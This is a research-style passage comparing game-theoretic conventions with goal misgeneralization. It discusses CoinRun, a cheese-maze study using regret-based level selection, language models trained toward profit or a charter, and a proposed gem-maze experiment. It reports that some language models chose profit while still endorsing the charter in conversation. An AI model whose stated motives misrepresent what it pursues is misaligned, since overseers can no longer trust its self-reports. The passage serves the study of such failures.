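Now suppose the diners each get 1.01 for meeting at Luigi's and still get 1 for meeting at Fabio's. Meeting at Fabio's remains an equilibrium, because a diner who goes to Luigi's alone drops from 1 to 0. The equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who switches alone does worse. No bonus for meeting at Luigi's, however large, can change this, because a diner who goes there alone doesn't receive it.

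The bonus also has little effect on learning. A diner should choose Luigi's if the probability that the other will go there is at least 1/2.01, or 49.8 per cent. With exact gradient ascent and random starting points, as in the stag hunt calculation, the bonus raises the chance of ending up at Luigi's only from 50 to 50.5 per cent.

Real training is not perfectly thorough, so an agent can keep a wrong goal despite some evidence against it. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a mouse whose cheese is nearly always in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner still earns at least 99 per cent of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1 per cent of the best score might well produce a mouse that does this.

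In two of their three games, the wrong goal persisted until about 10 per cent of training levels penalized it. In the third, 1 per cent was enough to remove it. Langosco and colleagues had found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun.

The language models that Baines and colleagues trained were also sensitive to small amounts of contrary evidence. Changing 2 per cent of the later examples to favour profit cut charter-following from 90 to 13 per cent in the models that had read about the charter. Changing 2 per cent to favour the charter cut profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent in the models that had not.

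A designer can also strengthen such evidence by training the agent on levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. This shortfall is called regret, and ROTATE calculates it for partners. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to select levels. In the cheese game, all their regret-based methods taught the agent the right goal when only 1 per cent of the original levels penalized the wrong one.

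The same remedy works less well for conventions. A mouse that can see the cheese can learn to do the right thing in every maze, so its regret can fall to zero. But a diner who must choose before learning anything about their partner will have some regret with at least one kind of partner. Going to Luigi's with probability *q* gives a regret of 1 − *q* with a partner who goes to Luigi's and *q* with one who goes to Fabio's, and the larger of the two is always at least 0.5.

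### Conventions in groups of language models

An equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player, so whether a diner who always goes to Luigi's is at an equilibrium depends on what the other diner does. A learned goal belongs to one agent, such as the CoinRun agent, which runs to the right in a game with no other players.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a case in which tests of individuals failed to predict the group's behavior. The experiment used groups of 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step, two randomly drawn agents chose a name from a list of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent had access only to the results of its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider group.

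With all four models tested, the groups came to agree on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds. Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten were equally good. This happened even with two models whose agents had shown no detectable bias on their first move.

The researchers traced the bias in a version with only two names, M and Q. After one history of two mismatches, agents chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the two letters in that history, agents chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The two rates would have been the same for an unbiased agent.

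This makes the bias less purely collective than it first appears. A researcher could find it by showing a single model both histories. The first-move test missed it because the agents had no history yet. The convention itself is collective, though, since each agent keeps using a name because the others do.

Conventions can also change without anyone retraining the agents. After a group had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other name. When they added enough of these agents, the whole group switched, though it took more of them to overturn a favoured name than an unfavoured one. The original agents were still trying to match their partners, so they had changed their convention but not their goal.

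### Failing, or succeeding at the wrong thing

Many coordination failures produce little or no reward. A diner waiting alone at Luigi's gets nothing, and an Overcooked agent that freezes beside an unfamiliar partner scores about zero. An agent with the wrong goal can do much more damage, because it still has its skills and uses them to pursue that goal.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skilfully round every obstacle and kept losing points. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

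This is the weakest of the four differences. Some OvercookedV2 agents also kept working in cross-play but delivered the wrong dishes because they misread a partner's signals. The agent with the false guide made a similar mistake because it had learned in training to trust whoever was leading.

A better way to distinguish the two is to ask what would change the agent's behavior. A cook that aims to deliver the right dish but misreads a signal should stop relying on that signal once deliveries start to fail, if it has learned to adapt. The sphere agent could see its past rewards but kept following the guide.

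### Randomized rewards produce goals first

Before any fine-tuning, the policies that reward randomization produces are better described as a sample of goals than as a sample of the original game's equilibria, because they were trained on different rewards. For example, a Monster-Hunt agent may walk past an apple because its training reward penalized eating apples, not because it is following a convention with its partner. HSP deliberately leaves its biased cooks without fine-tuning.

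RPG's fine-tuning pushes the chosen pair toward an equilibrium of the original game, but it can correct only behavior that occurs during that training. Suppose two agents learned to chase the monster under weights that rewarded meeting it alone, and they now always hunt together. They never meet the monster alone during fine-tuning, so the restored penalty for doing so never affects them. With a new partner who only eats apples, either agent might keep chasing the monster and lose 2 points each time it meets the monster alone.

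Brown and Young's results make this more plausible, since their agents also trained on one reward and then another, and kept some of their earlier preferences. So two fine-tuned pairs could play the same equilibrium of the original game and still have different learned goals.

### Why behavior doesn't settle the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal by finding a reward that explains its behavior. The stag hunt illustrates why this method often can't identify the true reward, a limitation that Langosco and colleagues note.

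A hunter whose partner rarely hunts stag might always hunt hare for either of two reasons. The hunter may have the payoffs used throughout, with 4 for a joint stag hunt, and be playing safe, or may have a hidden reward that makes hare better whatever the partner does. A new partner who hunts stag 90 per cent of the time would show which explanation is right, provided the hunter can adapt. Under the usual payoffs, stag is then worth 3.1 on average and hare 2.8, so a hunter with those payoffs should switch to stag, while one with the hidden reward should keep hunting hare.

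Even a test with every possible partner would leave a good deal open. Compare these two sets of payoffs for one hunter:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs: hunter chooses stag | 4 | −5 |
| Usual payoffs: hunter chooses hare | 3 | 1 |
| Altered payoffs: hunter chooses stag | −6 | −5 |
| Altered payoffs: hunter chooses hare | −7 | 1 |

The altered payoffs are 10 points lower whenever the partner hunts stag. The hunter can't affect what the partner does, so this changes neither the gap between stag and hare nor the threshold of 6/7. A hunter with the original payoffs and one with the altered payoffs therefore make the same choice with any given partner. But the first is best off when both players hunt stag, and the second when both hunt hare. If they could influence their partners, the first would encourage them to hunt stag and the second would encourage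 them to hunt hare.

Yu and colleagues' lemma gives a hidden reward for any fixed policy, even standing in a corner. If every such reward counted as a goal, calling an agent goal-directed would be meaningless.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's behavior. In one, the agent pursues some reward, and in the other, it is a device that follows a fixed rule. They call the behavior goal-directed if the first explanation makes it more probable on average. The calculation gives a probability for each possible reward, and the result depends on which rewards and rules the researcher initially considered likely.

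Researchers also need a baseline for what an agent would achieve by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59 per cent of levels. This was weak evidence that it was looking for the coin, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 per cent and the standard agent often ran straight past it. The standard agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation.

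What a language model writes about its motives can be equally misleading. After training on the 2 per cent of contrary examples, Baines and colleagues' charter-trained models mostly chose profit, but in conversation they endorsed the charter about as often as they did without those examples.

Looking inside the network may help. Yang and Park trained a weak network to copy a strong one's predictions, but it generalized badly when they taught it the angle task. It generalized much better when they made it copy the strong network's internal representation of the cities. This result concerns ability rather than goals, but it suggests that two networks can behave almost identically while differing internally in ways that will matter later.

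### What the comparison is good for

The comparison supports training several agents with different seeds and comparing them under new conditions before trusting any of them. Cross-play makes this comparison for conventions. For goals, the new conditions must separate outcomes that occurred together in training, as moving the coin did.

Reward randomization could also help researchers test methods for inferring goals. They would know the randomized reward each agent was trained on, so they could check whether a method recovers it from the agent's behavior. The agent's learned goal might still differ from that reward, as the CoinRun agent's did, so they would first need to test the agent in varied situations.

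RPG's search method applies less well to learned goals. It finds the best equilibrium by scoring each pair of policies in the original game, but this score can't distinguish between goals that earn the same training reward. The basin calculations for the stag hunt also don't predict how often a language model will learn a wrong goal, because they depend on each player's reward changing with the other's policy, which has no equivalent when an agent trains alone.

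### An experiment to test it

A researcher could test this directly in a small maze with a red gem and a green gem that are always equally far away. In the solo version, an agent earns 1 point for reaching either gem. In the paired version, two agents each earn 1 point only if they go to the same gem, and neither can see the other until both have chosen. The researcher would train agents on each version with 100 seeds, enough to measure an even split to within about 10 percentage points, and record how often each agent chooses red.

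If the two problems are alike, both versions should produce some runs that firmly prefer red and others that firmly prefer green. If the differences described above matter, solo agents should show the whole range of preferences between red and green, while pairs should cluster at the two ends. The researcher then raises the reward for red to 1.01 and continues every run. Solo agents should drift toward red, though perhaps slowly, and pairs that settled on green should stay there.

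A further stage would test whether training with altered rewards gives agents goals that last after the ordinary reward is restored. It needs a maze where agents can see each other, and two groups of pairs that both go to the red gem. One group settled on red under the ordinary reward. The other trained with a large bonus for red and was then fine-tuned without it. The researcher keeps one agent's partner beside the green gem. An agent that was only following a convention should join its partner, while one that learned the goal of reaching red should go to red alone.

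Either agent might also fail because it has never seen a partner stand still. Both groups should first practise joining a stationary partner in mazes with gems of other colours, so that they learn the skill without learning anything about red or green. If the second group still went to red more often, fine-tuning would have changed the reward without fully removing the goal.
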